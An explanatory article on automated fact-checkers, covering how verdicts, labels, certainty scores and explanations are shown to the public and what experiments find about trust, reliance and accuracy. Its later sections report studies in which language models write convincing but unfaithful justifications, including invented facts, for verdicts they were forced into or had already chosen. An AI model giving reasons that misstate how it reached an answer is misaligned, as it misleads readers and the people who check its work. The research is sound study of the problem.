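# Automated fact-checkers for the public: how verdicts and explanations are displayed, and how far users trust them

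## What a public fact-checking system shows its users

Automated fact-checking software judges whether a claim is true. It searches for relevant documents and returns a verdict such as "true", "false" or "misleading", usually with a few sentences of explanation. Professional fact-checkers use these tools in their work, and the public increasingly uses them too, because chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) will check a claim for anyone who asks.

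Members of the public seldom see how a system reached its verdict, so they have to decide whether to believe it from what is displayed. Since the systems are sometimes wrong, a good display should lead people to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. These aims conflict more often than one might expect, because a feature that makes verdicts more convincing overall also makes the wrong ones more convincing, unless it gives the reader a way to tell right from wrong.

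### One claim through the system

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production, and later systems tend to follow much the same order. One claim that can illustrate these stages is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating the energy that went into building it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives this claim as an example from an experiment in which 208 online participants judged the output of an AI fact-checker.

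The first step is to choose a claim. Software can scan posts or speeches for statements worth checking, while chatbot users choose a claim by asking about it. Warren and colleagues took their claims from a dataset of statements that professional sites such as Snopes and Full Fact had already examined. The system may then have to break the claim into parts. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a language-model agent (a model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine) written guides to the methods of human experts. One guide covers splitting a complex claim into small questions that evidence can answer. For the windmill claim, these might be how much energy construction takes, how much a turbine delivers over its life, and whether the professor quoted in a meme on the subject actually said what the meme attributes to them.

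Next the system looks for evidence, typically with an ordinary search engine. Search engines rank pages by relevance, as *Show Me the Work* (2025) points out, and relevance is a poor guide to whether a page will help settle a claim. For example, a page that just repeats the windmill meme is highly relevant to it. Researchers long neglected this stage. *Show Me the Work* cites a content analysis in which only 31% of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. Newer agents search more thoroughly. The guides in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* rank sources in four tiers, require a search for counter-evidence and give criteria for when to stop. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can go through up to eight rounds, choosing among general web search, two scholarly search tools and, for claims that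 a computer can test directly, running code.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much retrieval improves accuracy. It compares several systems on *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a benchmark of 4,568 real claims. On the benchmark's development set, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached the right verdict on 53.2% of claims from memory alone. InFact, a system that gave the same model a store of web articles to draw on, reached 72.4%. The models are now old, so the 19-point gap is more useful than the absolute figures.

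The system then gives a verdict. For the windmill claim, Warren and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model two documents and had it choose between true and false, and it chose false. The AVeriTeC benchmark has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The windmill claim shows why the choice of labels matters. The passage that the meme distorts says that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. "False" is a fair verdict on the claim as most people would read it. Read literally, with weight on the word "could", the claim is partly true, and a checker with a label for cherry-picking might well have used it. Human annotators also have difficulty choosing a verdict. Their agreement on AVeriTeC verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is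 chance and 1 is perfect, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call substantial. Most research on this subject counts a verdict as right if it matches the judgement of professional fact-checkers or trained annotators, so the standard for a right verdict is itself somewhat imprecise.

Last, the system writes its explanation. In the windmill case, the researchers prompted the model to explain its "false" verdict by citing or summarising the evidence. It produced three numbered points: the meme misrepresents a quotation, well-sited windmills repay their construction energy quickly, and, according to the second document, making a turbine does not take more energy than the turbine produces in its working life. The explanation is clear and matches the documents, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that these points led the model to answer "false". *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking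 in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests this connection by deleting the supporting evidence and running the check again. A system that depended on the evidence should then answer that it has too little information, but current systems tend to return the same verdict. The evidence a user sees (the documents) is therefore distinct from the explanation (the system's account of them), even when the explanation consists mostly of quotations.

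### The parts of the display and the places where people meet it

A user may see up to five things: a verdict label, an explanation, the evidence, a certainty score, and the name of whoever did the checking. Participants in the windmill experiment saw most of these on one page, which the researchers had laid out like a news dashboard. The page showed the claim with the predicted verdict, "False", and a certainty of 31%. The explanation appeared below, along with two boxes that participants could click to see the documents. Participants knew only that the checker was an AI system, and the researchers had removed the names of the evidence's sources.

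Warren and colleagues computed the 31% score from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers. A low score means that the model gave the possible answers similar probabilities. Few people outside the field would guess this from a percentage next to the word "False", and a reader could easily take the 31% for the chance that the verdict is right. With only two possible verdicts, though, a 31% chance of "false" would mean a 69% chance of "true", and the system would have answered "true".

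Most products show only some of the five parts, depending on how they are deployed. The shortest form is a label on a post, which is a word or short phrase, perhaps with a link to a longer article. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, notes under posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads have at most 500 characters, must link to a supporting source and don't name their authors. Unlike labels, these notes offer background or context and need not contain a verdict, so readers often have to infer one. Meta modelled its system on X's older one, where both people and AI programs can now propose notes, which people rate before any reader sees them.

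A chatbot gives its verdict and explanation together in a paragraph of prose. On X, many users tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and everyone who reads the thread can see the answer. Some search and chat products build the check into the answer. Warren and colleagues mention Google Gemini's "double-check response" feature and the research search tool Consensus, both of which show source documents in the same window as the AI's text.

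The checker's name is the detail users can rely on least, because a fact-check under a journalist's byline may depend heavily on software. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work. Of those that answered a question about disclosure, 40% tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, 4.6% do not, and about half said the question did not apply to them.

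### Why machines are taking on the work

Human fact-checking has begun to shrink. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), produced for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that has tracked the field since 2014, counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. That is still more than twice as many as ten years ago, but more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only ten opened. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025.

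A decision by Meta accounts for part of this. Meta had worked with outside fact-checkers since 2016, labelling posts they rated false and often showing them to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. The change took effect on 7 April 2025, and Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) confirms that American users would see no new fact-check labels from that day. Meta argued that experts, like everyone else, have political biases, and that these had affected what some of them chose to check. The programme continues in other countries, but its share of fact-checkers' revenue, averaged across organisations, fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, where it intends to move away from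 fact-checkers once it is confident that the notes work well.

Meta replaced its expert fact-checkers with a crowd of contributors, and automation plays only an indirect role. The system publishes a note when contributors who usually disagree both rate it helpful, which it initially determined using X's openly published algorithm. The crowd's coverage is disputed. Meta says it now attaches notes to twice as many posts a day as it used to label. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025; the figure for X was 20.5%. These findings and Meta's claim can both be true, since contributors may be annotating different posts from those professionals would choose.

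Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, works from Meta's own totals of 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, which come to 0.036 published notes per contributor, and asks how long people will go on writing notes that nobody sees. The Oversight Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) urges the company not to consider notes a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. (The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content.)

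All this leaves many false posts with nothing attached to them, whereas an automated checker can answer at once, at any hour, about any post. It does best with old claims. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Cameron Martel, a marketing scholar at Johns Hopkins who studies warning labels, says that AI can be very helpful against common myths that others have already debunked, but that it is troubling to see people use it on unfolding events. A system that searches the web handles news better than one that works from memory, but it still depends on someone having published reliable information. In the windmill check, for example, the first of the two documents behind the verdict is, judging by its headline, a fact-check that a person had to write. Fact-checkers also seem to expect AI to support their work rather than replace it. When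 the International Fact-Checking Network asked them to look three years ahead, 73% thought AI would assist them, and only 5.8% thought it would take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

How well a display works depends on how it affects readers, and researchers measure this effect in several ways that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually record with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how often a person accepts the system's verdicts. Accepting a wrong verdict is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

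Questionnaires are a cheap way to measure trust, but trust predicted reliance only loosely in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI's verdicts. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups of participants. One of these results may be an error, since the groups did not differ reliably in either trust or acceptance, which makes a positive correlation overall hard to reconcile with negative ones in every group.

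A simpler reason trust and reliance differ is that trust applies to the system as a whole, while people decide whether to rely on it one verdict at a time. The same participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a difference that no single level of trust can explain. They had documents to read and some knowledge of their own. A sceptic may accept a verdict after finding that the evidence supports it, or only because time is running out (participants had five minutes per claim), and a trusting user may reject a verdict on a subject they know well.

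What matters in the end is how often the user finishes with the right answer. Let p be the share of the system's verdicts that are right, a the rate at which users accept right verdicts, and b the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The user's accuracy A is then

A = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term counts right verdicts that the user accepts, and the second counts wrong verdicts that the user rejects. The formula assumes that every claim is either true or false, so a user who rejects a wrong verdict arrives at the right one. It somewhat overstates the user's accuracy when there are four possible labels, or when the user rejects a verdict and stays undecided.

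In a hypothetical example, a system gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. Users accept 90% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. They end up correct on 80 claims (72 right verdicts accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected), the same number as if they had accepted every verdict, because they also rejected 8 right ones. The designers then add a persuasive explanation, and users accept 95% of the right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones. Users now accept 94 verdicts instead of 84, so their reliance on the system has risen, and their trust very likely has too, but they are correct on only 78 claims (76 right verdicts accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected).

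A also depends heavily on p, the share of verdicts that are right, which experimenters set themselves. Warren and colleagues made half of their AI's verdicts wrong. With the acceptance rates they measured, and counting "do more research" as a rejection, A is 69%, well above the 50% that would result from accepting every verdict. If 90% of the verdicts were right and people behaved the same way, A would be 73%, while accepting every verdict would give 90%. People would probably behave differently with a better system, but suspicion is more useful in an experiment with many wrong verdicts, so the results may not carry over to a checker that is usually right.

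Many studies measure discernment, the difference between a person's belief in true claims and their belief in false ones, rather than acceptance rates. Researchers can measure discernment in people who saw no verdict, which gives them a baseline that acceptance rates cannot provide. Measuring it also helps them avoid mistaking general suspicion for good judgement. A warning that lowers belief in true and false headlines by the same amount does not change discernment, but it would seem to work if researchers looked only at the false headlines.

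## Verdict labels and warnings

People see a verdict label before any explanation, and many see only the label, because platforms often keep the reasons behind a link. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual labels, which appear next to a post that remains readable, from interstitial warnings, which cover the post until the user clicks through. Both give readers almost nothing to test the verdict against. Readers who know the subject can compare the label with what they know, but others have to rely on their opinion of the checker and how plausible the post first seemed. A label alone can therefore persuade people to accept correct verdicts, but it gives them little help in rejecting wrong ones.

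### Labels that are always right

Research on human fact-checkers' labels provides a benchmark for automated ones. Cameron Martel and David Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans and asked whether they believed the headlines or would want to share them. Half the participants saw warning labels on the false headlines, and the other half saw no labels. The labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%, according to Glauser. Even among people with low trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. Here too, trust is a poor guide to reliance, since many of these people acted on the verdicts of checkers they said they distrusted.

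The percentages are relative to the control group. If 40% of people believe a headline without a label, a 28% reduction means about 29% believe it with one, a fall of 11 percentage points. Most of the experiments below report percentage points or positions on a rating scale, so their figures look smaller than Martel and Rand's even where the effects are similar.

The benchmark also reflects favourable conditions, because only false headlines carried warnings and so every label was correct. The results show how far people accept correct labels, but not how they respond to wrong ones. Automated labels would do as well only if the system were very accurate and readers took it as seriously as they take human fact-checkers.

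### An AI checker with its errors left in

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They showed the same 40 real political headlines to 2,159 people who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, race, education and party. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers used separate groups because thinking about accuracy first changes people's choices about sharing.

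Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and some could click a button to reveal the answer. The researchers had told ChatGPT what each headline claimed and asked whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT answered in prose, so this was not strictly a test of bare labels. But three of the researchers sorted each answer into "true", "false" or "unsure", which allows the effects of the three verdicts to be compared.

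ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave unsure answers for the other two. It identified only three of the 20 true headlines as true, called four false, and gave unsure answers for the other 13. Many of the unsure answers included statements that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it.

On average, the answers did not help. Discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower among participants who had to see the answers than in the control group. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1, so there may have been no effect. Discernment in sharing did not change noticeably.

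The average conceals some larger effects. The table compares people who had to see ChatGPT's answers with people who saw none, in percentage points.

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | no significant change | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | no significant change | no significant change |
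| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | no significant change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | no significant change | no significant change |

People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was "unsure". These six headlines out of 40, four true and two false, account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and two headlines are weak evidence for a general claim about "unsure" verdicts. The evidence for the true headlines is stronger, with a confidence interval from −19 to −7 points.

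It is unclear why an unsure answer would make a false headline more credible. Readers who found the headline absurd may have learned from the answer that the event was at least possible. Or, because over half of ChatGPT's answers were "false", readers may have taken anything milder as a sign that the headline might be true. DeVerna and colleagues note that the finding contradicts earlier research, in which people tended to take an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false.

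The last row of the table is also odd, because eighteen correct "false" verdicts did not significantly reduce belief, whereas Martel and Rand found a large reduction. Other participants in the experiment saw fact-checks written by people, which opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false and then mentioned the publisher's reputation. These checks raised discernment by 18 points, but nearly 16 of those points came from greater belief in true headlines, and belief in false ones hardly changed. Something about the headlines used or the participants apparently made belief in false headlines hard to reduce, whoever did the checking.

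This makes the contrast between human and AI checks less informative than it looks. The human checks gave a clear, correct verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. The researchers also collected the data for the human condition about a year later, at reviewers' request, and did not tell participants that people had written the checks. The 18-point gain therefore shows the value of clear, correct verdicts, but not whether readers prefer a human checker, which a later section discusses.

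### People who choose to look

Platforms could put AI verdicts behind a button, so that people see them only if they choose to. DeVerna and colleagues found that this made no difference to average discernment, which was only 0.3 points lower in the belief group than in the control group. Participants opened the answers for slightly more than half of the headlines, but few people were near that average. About half opened nearly all 40 answers (37 on average), and the rest opened seven or eight.

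Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher when participants had opened the answer than when they had not. Willingness to share was also higher when they had opened it, by 29 to 39 points, for every combination of headline and verdict. These gaps are more likely to reflect differences between the people who opened the answers and those who did not than an effect of reading them. Most participants opened either nearly all of the answers or very few, so the comparison is largely between two groups of people, and those who opened most answers may have been readier to believe and share headlines. DeVerna and colleagues warn that the comparison is not causal and suggest that many participants had made up their minds before they clicked.

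The verdicts still had some visible effect. Belief was lower among those who looked at them only for true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, where the gap was 17 points. An optional check thus seems to reach people already interested in the headline or the tool, and leaves them exposed to its errors.

### Which of these results are out of date

The researchers collected the ChatGPT data in March 2023, from a model that is now very old. It answered from its training data alone, and the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so its many unsure answers may largely reflect events missing from that data. Current chatbots can search the web and would probably confirm most of the 20 true headlines. The error pattern is therefore out of date, and so is the average result, since a checker that rarely gives an unsure verdict on true headlines might well improve discernment.

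The effect of a given verdict depends less on the model, because a reader who sees the word "false" under a true headline doesn't know which model produced it or how often that model errs. People who have since got used to better chatbots may now defer to a wrong verdict more than participants did in 2023, but this experiment can't test that.

"False" labels would be wrong more often in an ordinary feed than in the experiment, because half of the experiment's headlines were false, whereas most posts in a feed are not. ChatGPT labeled 22 headlines false and was right about 18 of them, or 82%. If it checked 1,000 posts of which 100 were false, with the same error rates, it would flag 90 of the false posts but also 180 of the 900 true ones, so only a third of its "false" labels would be right. Even a hypothetical newer system that caught 95% of false posts and wrongly flagged only 2% of true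 ones would produce 18 wrong labels alongside 95 right ones. About one label in six would still be on a true post, and people who saw the label might well believe the post less.

### The Kyiv labels

Users sometimes receive wrong labels, and it can be hard to tell who is responsible for them. On the night of 14–15 June 2026, a Russian missile and drone attack hit the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery complex on UNESCO's World Heritage List (Euronews, 2026). Facebook and Instagram then marked many accurate posts about the attack as false. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) gives the example of Nataliia Shknieieva, a woman in Sydney who shared the news on Facebook and soon received a notice that her post was false according to Meta's third-party fact-checking partner. Other Ukrainians in Australia received similar notices. On 25 June, Instagram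 flagged a picture of the burning monastery that a Ukrainian news outlet had posted, again citing outside fact-checkers.

That outlet, The Kyiv Independent (2026), traced the labels to one questionable photo and a technical glitch at Meta. By this account, people may have had good reason to doubt the photo, but software then labelled posts that deserved no such doubt. A likely source of the fault is the software that Meta's programme uses to copy a fact-checker's rating to matching posts. No AI system seems to have concluded that the attack had not happened, so the case is not evidence of how well AI judges claims. It does show that automation can produce wrong labels at scale even when the verdicts come from people.

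The notices credited the verdict to fact-checkers and did not mention software, so users had good reason to blame fact-checkers for the software's mistake. At the time, Euronews reports, pro-Russian accounts were spreading fake images of photographers waiting on rooftops as supposed proof that Ukraine had staged the strike. A "false" label on a genuine photo of the fire would lend support to that story. If readers responded as participants did in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the labels would have made some of them doubt a real attack.

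### Posts without a label

Labels also affect how readers judge unlabeled posts. If a platform marks some posts as false, a reader may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments published in 2020 and called it the implied truth effect. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did participants who saw no warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also put a "verified" mark on some of the true headlines, presumably because participants then took a missing label to mean that nobody had checked the headline.

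The assumption isn't foolish in itself. Let q be the share of posts that are false, and c the share of false posts that get a label. If no true post gets one, the chance that an unlabelled post is false is

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

Suppose that 20% of posts are false. If the system labels 90% of them, the chance that an unlabelled post is false drops to 2.4%, and readers can reasonably find the missing label reassuring. Mantzarlis examined crowd-written notes on Instagram and found that they covered 3% of a set of posts that professionals had debunked. At that rate, the chance is 19.5%, so readers learn almost nothing from a missing label. People scrolling through a feed can't see what share of false posts get labelled, and an implied truth effect arises when they overestimate it.

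In *Reliability Matters*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that some readers made roughly the opposite mistake. In three online experiments, 2,692 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 news items about COVID-19 from 1 to 7. Half of the items were fake, and each of these carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. The real items had no label. Some participants saw only the warning, while others also saw a bar chart of the imaginary AI system's scores for the item's content, its source and the comments under it.

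In the first experiment, blue bars showed how credible each factor was. The charts appeared only under fake items, but they reduced belief in the real items and did not significantly reduce belief in the fake ones. The researchers suggest that participants learned from the charts what to look for, and then looked for fakes the system had missed. Two of the real items came from CNN, which some Americans regard as a source of fake news.

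This is compatible with the implied truth effect, because the two studies made different comparisons. Pennycook and colleagues compared warnings with no warnings. Seo and colleagues gave everyone warnings and varied what came with them, so they could not measure whether the warnings had already raised belief in the unlabelled items. Warnings might make unlabelled posts seem more credible, and a chart that encourages readers to judge for themselves might partly offset this. The added suspicion was misplaced in this experiment, since every unlabelled item was real, but it could be useful with a system that misses many false items.

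The second experiment compared the blue charts with red ones that showed how *false* each factor was. The red charts lowered the average rating of fake items to 2.89, compared with 3.17 for the warning alone and 3.22 for the blue charts, even though the scores on the red charts made a weaker case against the items. The researchers used the same scores in both versions, mostly ones and twos, which meant low credibility on the blue charts but low falsity on the red ones. Participants seem to have responded more to the colour and wording than to the scores. Because the colour and wording changed together, their effects can't be separated.

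In the third experiment, Seo and colleagues told participants in one phase that the AI system was fairly reliable and in another that it would probably make many mistakes, although the labels were equally accurate in both. The description made no overall difference to the ratings of fake items, which averaged 2.14 and 2.16, but people who saw the warning without a chart rated them slightly lower when they thought the system was reliable. Ratings of real items changed more, rising from 5.35 to 5.68 when the system was described as reliable. The claim of reliability thus mostly affected items that the system had not labelled. This was helpful here, but the same claim about a system with poor coverage would presumably also raise belief in the false posts it missed.

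Participants in all three experiments reported the most trust in the system when they saw the warning alone. In the second experiment, for instance, the warning alone scored 5.49 out of 7 for trust and the red charts scored 5.18, although the red charts reduced belief in fake news more. A company that chose between these two displays based on users' trust ratings would therefore pick the less effective one.

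These effects are small. The average rating of the same fake items fell from 3.65 in the first experiment to 2.15 in the third, a drop about five times as large as the difference between the red charts and the bare warning. Seo and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to the time that had passed. The participants were also unusually attentive, since the researchers excluded around 40% of recruits from the first two experiments, many for failing attention or comprehension checks. Tang and colleagues point out that in a real feed, people stop noticing labels they see all the time and grow sceptical of them after a few false alarms.

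### Two labels or a scale

Many claims are neither simply true nor simply false, but a system with two labels has to call them one or the other. Tang and colleagues tested probabilities as an alternative with 537 American participants. Each participant read one health post written in the style of social media and rated it from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), then saw an AI assistant's assessment and rated the post again. Some saw a verdict of just "true" or "false". Others saw a pie chart and a sentence giving the probabilities that the claim was true and that it was false. Both versions came with a short explanation.

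People's ratings generally moved towards the assistant's verdict. When the verdict leaned towards "false", ratings shifted by 3.4 points on average, and 56% of participants went from thinking the post was true to thinking it was false. When it leaned towards "true", ratings shifted by 1.8 points and only 13% switched the other way, probably because most people already believed the posts and their ratings had little room to rise. No group re-rated the post without seeing advice, so some of the movement may come from people feeling they were expected to change their answer.

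Tang and colleagues conclude that percentages led to more nuanced opinions than the two-way label, and made people feel better informed and more willing to use such a system. It is less clear whether the nuance was an improvement. The researchers chose three claims that scientific evidence supports and three that it does not, so the ideal answer was always near one end of the scale. A moderate view of a medical myth is more nuanced than rejecting it, but less accurate. The assistant also always leaned the right way, so the experiment didn't test whether a percentage helps people resist a wrong verdict, which is the main reason to show a percentage.

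A percentage can also be ambiguous, because it can show either how much of a claim is true or how sure the system is of its verdict. For example, a checker could be quite certain that the windmill claim from the previous section distorts a partly true statement. "Half true" would describe that verdict well, but "50% likely to be true" would suggest that the checker could not tell whether the claim was true. Tang and colleagues' display blurred this distinction. They designed the pie chart to show the proportion of evidence on each side, but the sentence next to it gave a probability. They drew the numbers at random, from 60 to 95% for the true claims and from 5 to 40% for the false ones.

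Those ranges leave out the middle of the scale, where a graded system would have to place its most doubtful cases. The closest evidence on how readers respond to such verdicts comes from the two false headlines for which ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. People believed those headlines more after reading it.

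## How machine-written explanations are made

A label alone gives readers little basis for checking a verdict. An explanation should help, but how much it helps depends on how the system made it. Some methods measure which parts of the input affected the verdict. Others generate an argument for the verdict that may have little to do with how the system reached it. Readers usually can't tell from the screen which kind of explanation they are seeing.

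### Four forms of explanation

Highlighting marks the words in the claim or the evidence that mattered most to the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, describes several ways to produce it. In the simplest method, software deletes or masks one word at a time, runs the model again and records how much its output changes. The words that cause the largest changes get the strongest highlighting. Other methods estimate each word's influence from the model's internal calculations. Because a verdict often depends on how the claim relates to the evidence, some newer methods score pairs of phrases instead of single words, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

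Highlights show readers where to look, but not how the marked words bear on the verdict. For one version of their windmill experiment, Warren and colleagues used software that pairs phrases in the claim with phrases in the documents. In the first document, it marked the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim. The words do match the claim, but they come from a headline that begins "No, a professor didn't say", so a reader who saw only the highlighted words would think the document supported the claim.

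A list of suspicious features works at a higher level. The system scores a post or media file on features its designers consider suspicious, then shows all the scores or only the most suspicious features. Seo and colleagues' experiments used a mock-up of this form, with bar charts rating an item's content, source and comments. Fact-checkers would like something similar for manipulated video. One in Poland, quoted in *Show Me the Work*, wanted timestamps and screenshots of the faults a detector had found so that she could show them to her readers. The detectors she and others used often returned only a verdict and a percentage. Anyone can check a listed clue such as a hand with six fingers. But clues go out of date as image generators improve, and a genuine photo with a false caption may have no suspicious features.

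Free-text explanations are now the most familiar form, since chatbots produce them by default. The model receives the claim and usually some evidence, and writes a few sentences of justification. The order in which it writes matters. Let x be the claim and evidence, v the verdict and e the explanation. A system that gives its verdict first draws

v from P(v | x), and then e from P(e | x, v)

The explanation depends on the verdict, but the verdict can't depend on the explanation, which didn't exist when the model chose it. Reversing the order gives

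e from P(e | x), and then v from P(v | x, e)

so that the text can influence the verdict.

A free-text explanation can summarise evidence, but a system can also write one without consulting any. Some summarising methods require a fact-check that a person has already written, so they are of little use for new claims. *REFLEX* (2025) describes a system that works without retrieved evidence, partly to avoid errors that outside documents might introduce. It learns from human-written explanations, so its own could read like a fact-checker's even though it has looked nothing up.

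In step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and then gives a verdict that follows from them. Developers adopted the technique mainly because it improves accuracy on hard problems. It also lets readers check each step. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its verdict, but the model may determine its answer early and fill in the steps afterwards.

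### How the windmill explanation came about

The explanation in the windmill experiment was free text with the verdict first. Warren and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt and asked the model for a verdict, followed by the three most influential links among the claim and the two documents. They lightly edited the results for length and layout, and made sure every explanation of this kind opened with a line introducing "the parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict.

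Another group of participants saw a single sentence in its place, which repeated that the system had judged the claim false with 31% certainty. That sentence contains nothing a reader can check. The full explanation names the document behind each of its points, so a reader can compare the two. (The longer text did not make participants reliably more or less likely to accept the AI's verdicts.)

The explanation contains two small errors. It presents one sentence as the professor's "original quote" when it is the fact-checker's paraphrase. It also says the second document "confirms" that turbines produce more energy than it takes to build them, but the document says only that an analysis does not show the opposite. Neither error undermines the verdict, and a reader could find both by checking the documents.

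The opening line is harder to check because it is a statement about cause, and the model had already answered "false" before it listed its reasons. All three worked examples in the prompt also ended in "false". If that pattern nudged the model towards the same answer, the explanation would not show it.

The same procedure produced explanations for wrong verdicts. For the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, the system gave the verdict "true" with 73% certainty, although one of its documents included the words "not all tea bags". Warren and colleagues report that the explanations were consistent with the system's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

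### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually led the system to its verdict. It can be one without the other. If a system called the windmill claim false because it resembled other memes in its training data, a faithful explanation would give that reason and persuade few people, while one based on turbine economics would be plausible but not faithful.

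People can also give unreliable explanations of their own choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested whether a fact-checking model would justify a verdict it should have rejected. The model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion language model, which can fill in a text in any order instead of writing from left to right, so an experimenter can fix the verdict first and let the model write the reasons around it. Devasier gave the model real claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark with the correct evidence but the wrong verdict. In 44% of cases, the model wrote reasons that contradicted the imposed verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% it did not, because of faulty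 logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other errors (6%).

The errors in two of the examples differ in how easily a reader could catch them. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, which is true. Forced to reject it, the model generated an explanation that dated the confirmation to 26 September. The evidence contained no dates, so anyone who checked it would find no support for this one. The other claim was that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. The evidence stated that the territory had never been on the agenda, and the explanation cited this as proof that it had been removed. The cited fact is accurate and only the inference is wrong, so a reader who checked the source might be reassured.

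The 56% figure comes from one small, unusual model that had room for only about 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of justification, and another AI model classified the errors. Large chatbots may well be less likely to justify a wrong verdict. But a chatbot that gives a wrong verdict first is in a similar position, because it writes its reasons after it has already stated the answer.

Asking a model to explain its mistake afterwards doesn't solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models could judge authors' ages from their writing, then told them the correct ages and asked for their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user and mentioned stereotyping in 68. In its own 114 explanations, GPT-4o never opened with thanks and mentioned stereotyping twice. Such wide differences on the same task suggest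 that these explanations reflect a model's habits of expression at least as much as the causes of its errors.

### Testing for faithfulness

Researchers can't read a model's reasoning directly, so they test whether it behaves as its explanation implies. For highlighted words the usual method is deletion. If h stands for the highlighted words, two quantities matter:

comprehensiveness = P(v | x) − P(v | x without h)

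sufficiency = P(v | x) − P(v | h alone)

If the highlights are faithful, the first number should be large, because removing the highlighted words weakens the verdict. The second should be close to zero, because those words alone are enough to sustain it.

Suppose a model gives "false" a probability of 80% on the windmill claim, and 45% after the sentence about good wind sites is deleted. The sentence evidently mattered. If the probability only drops to 78%, the model may not have used the sentence, or the debunking headline may have been enough without it. Deletion can also leave garbled text unlike the model's usual input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that the deleted text mattered.

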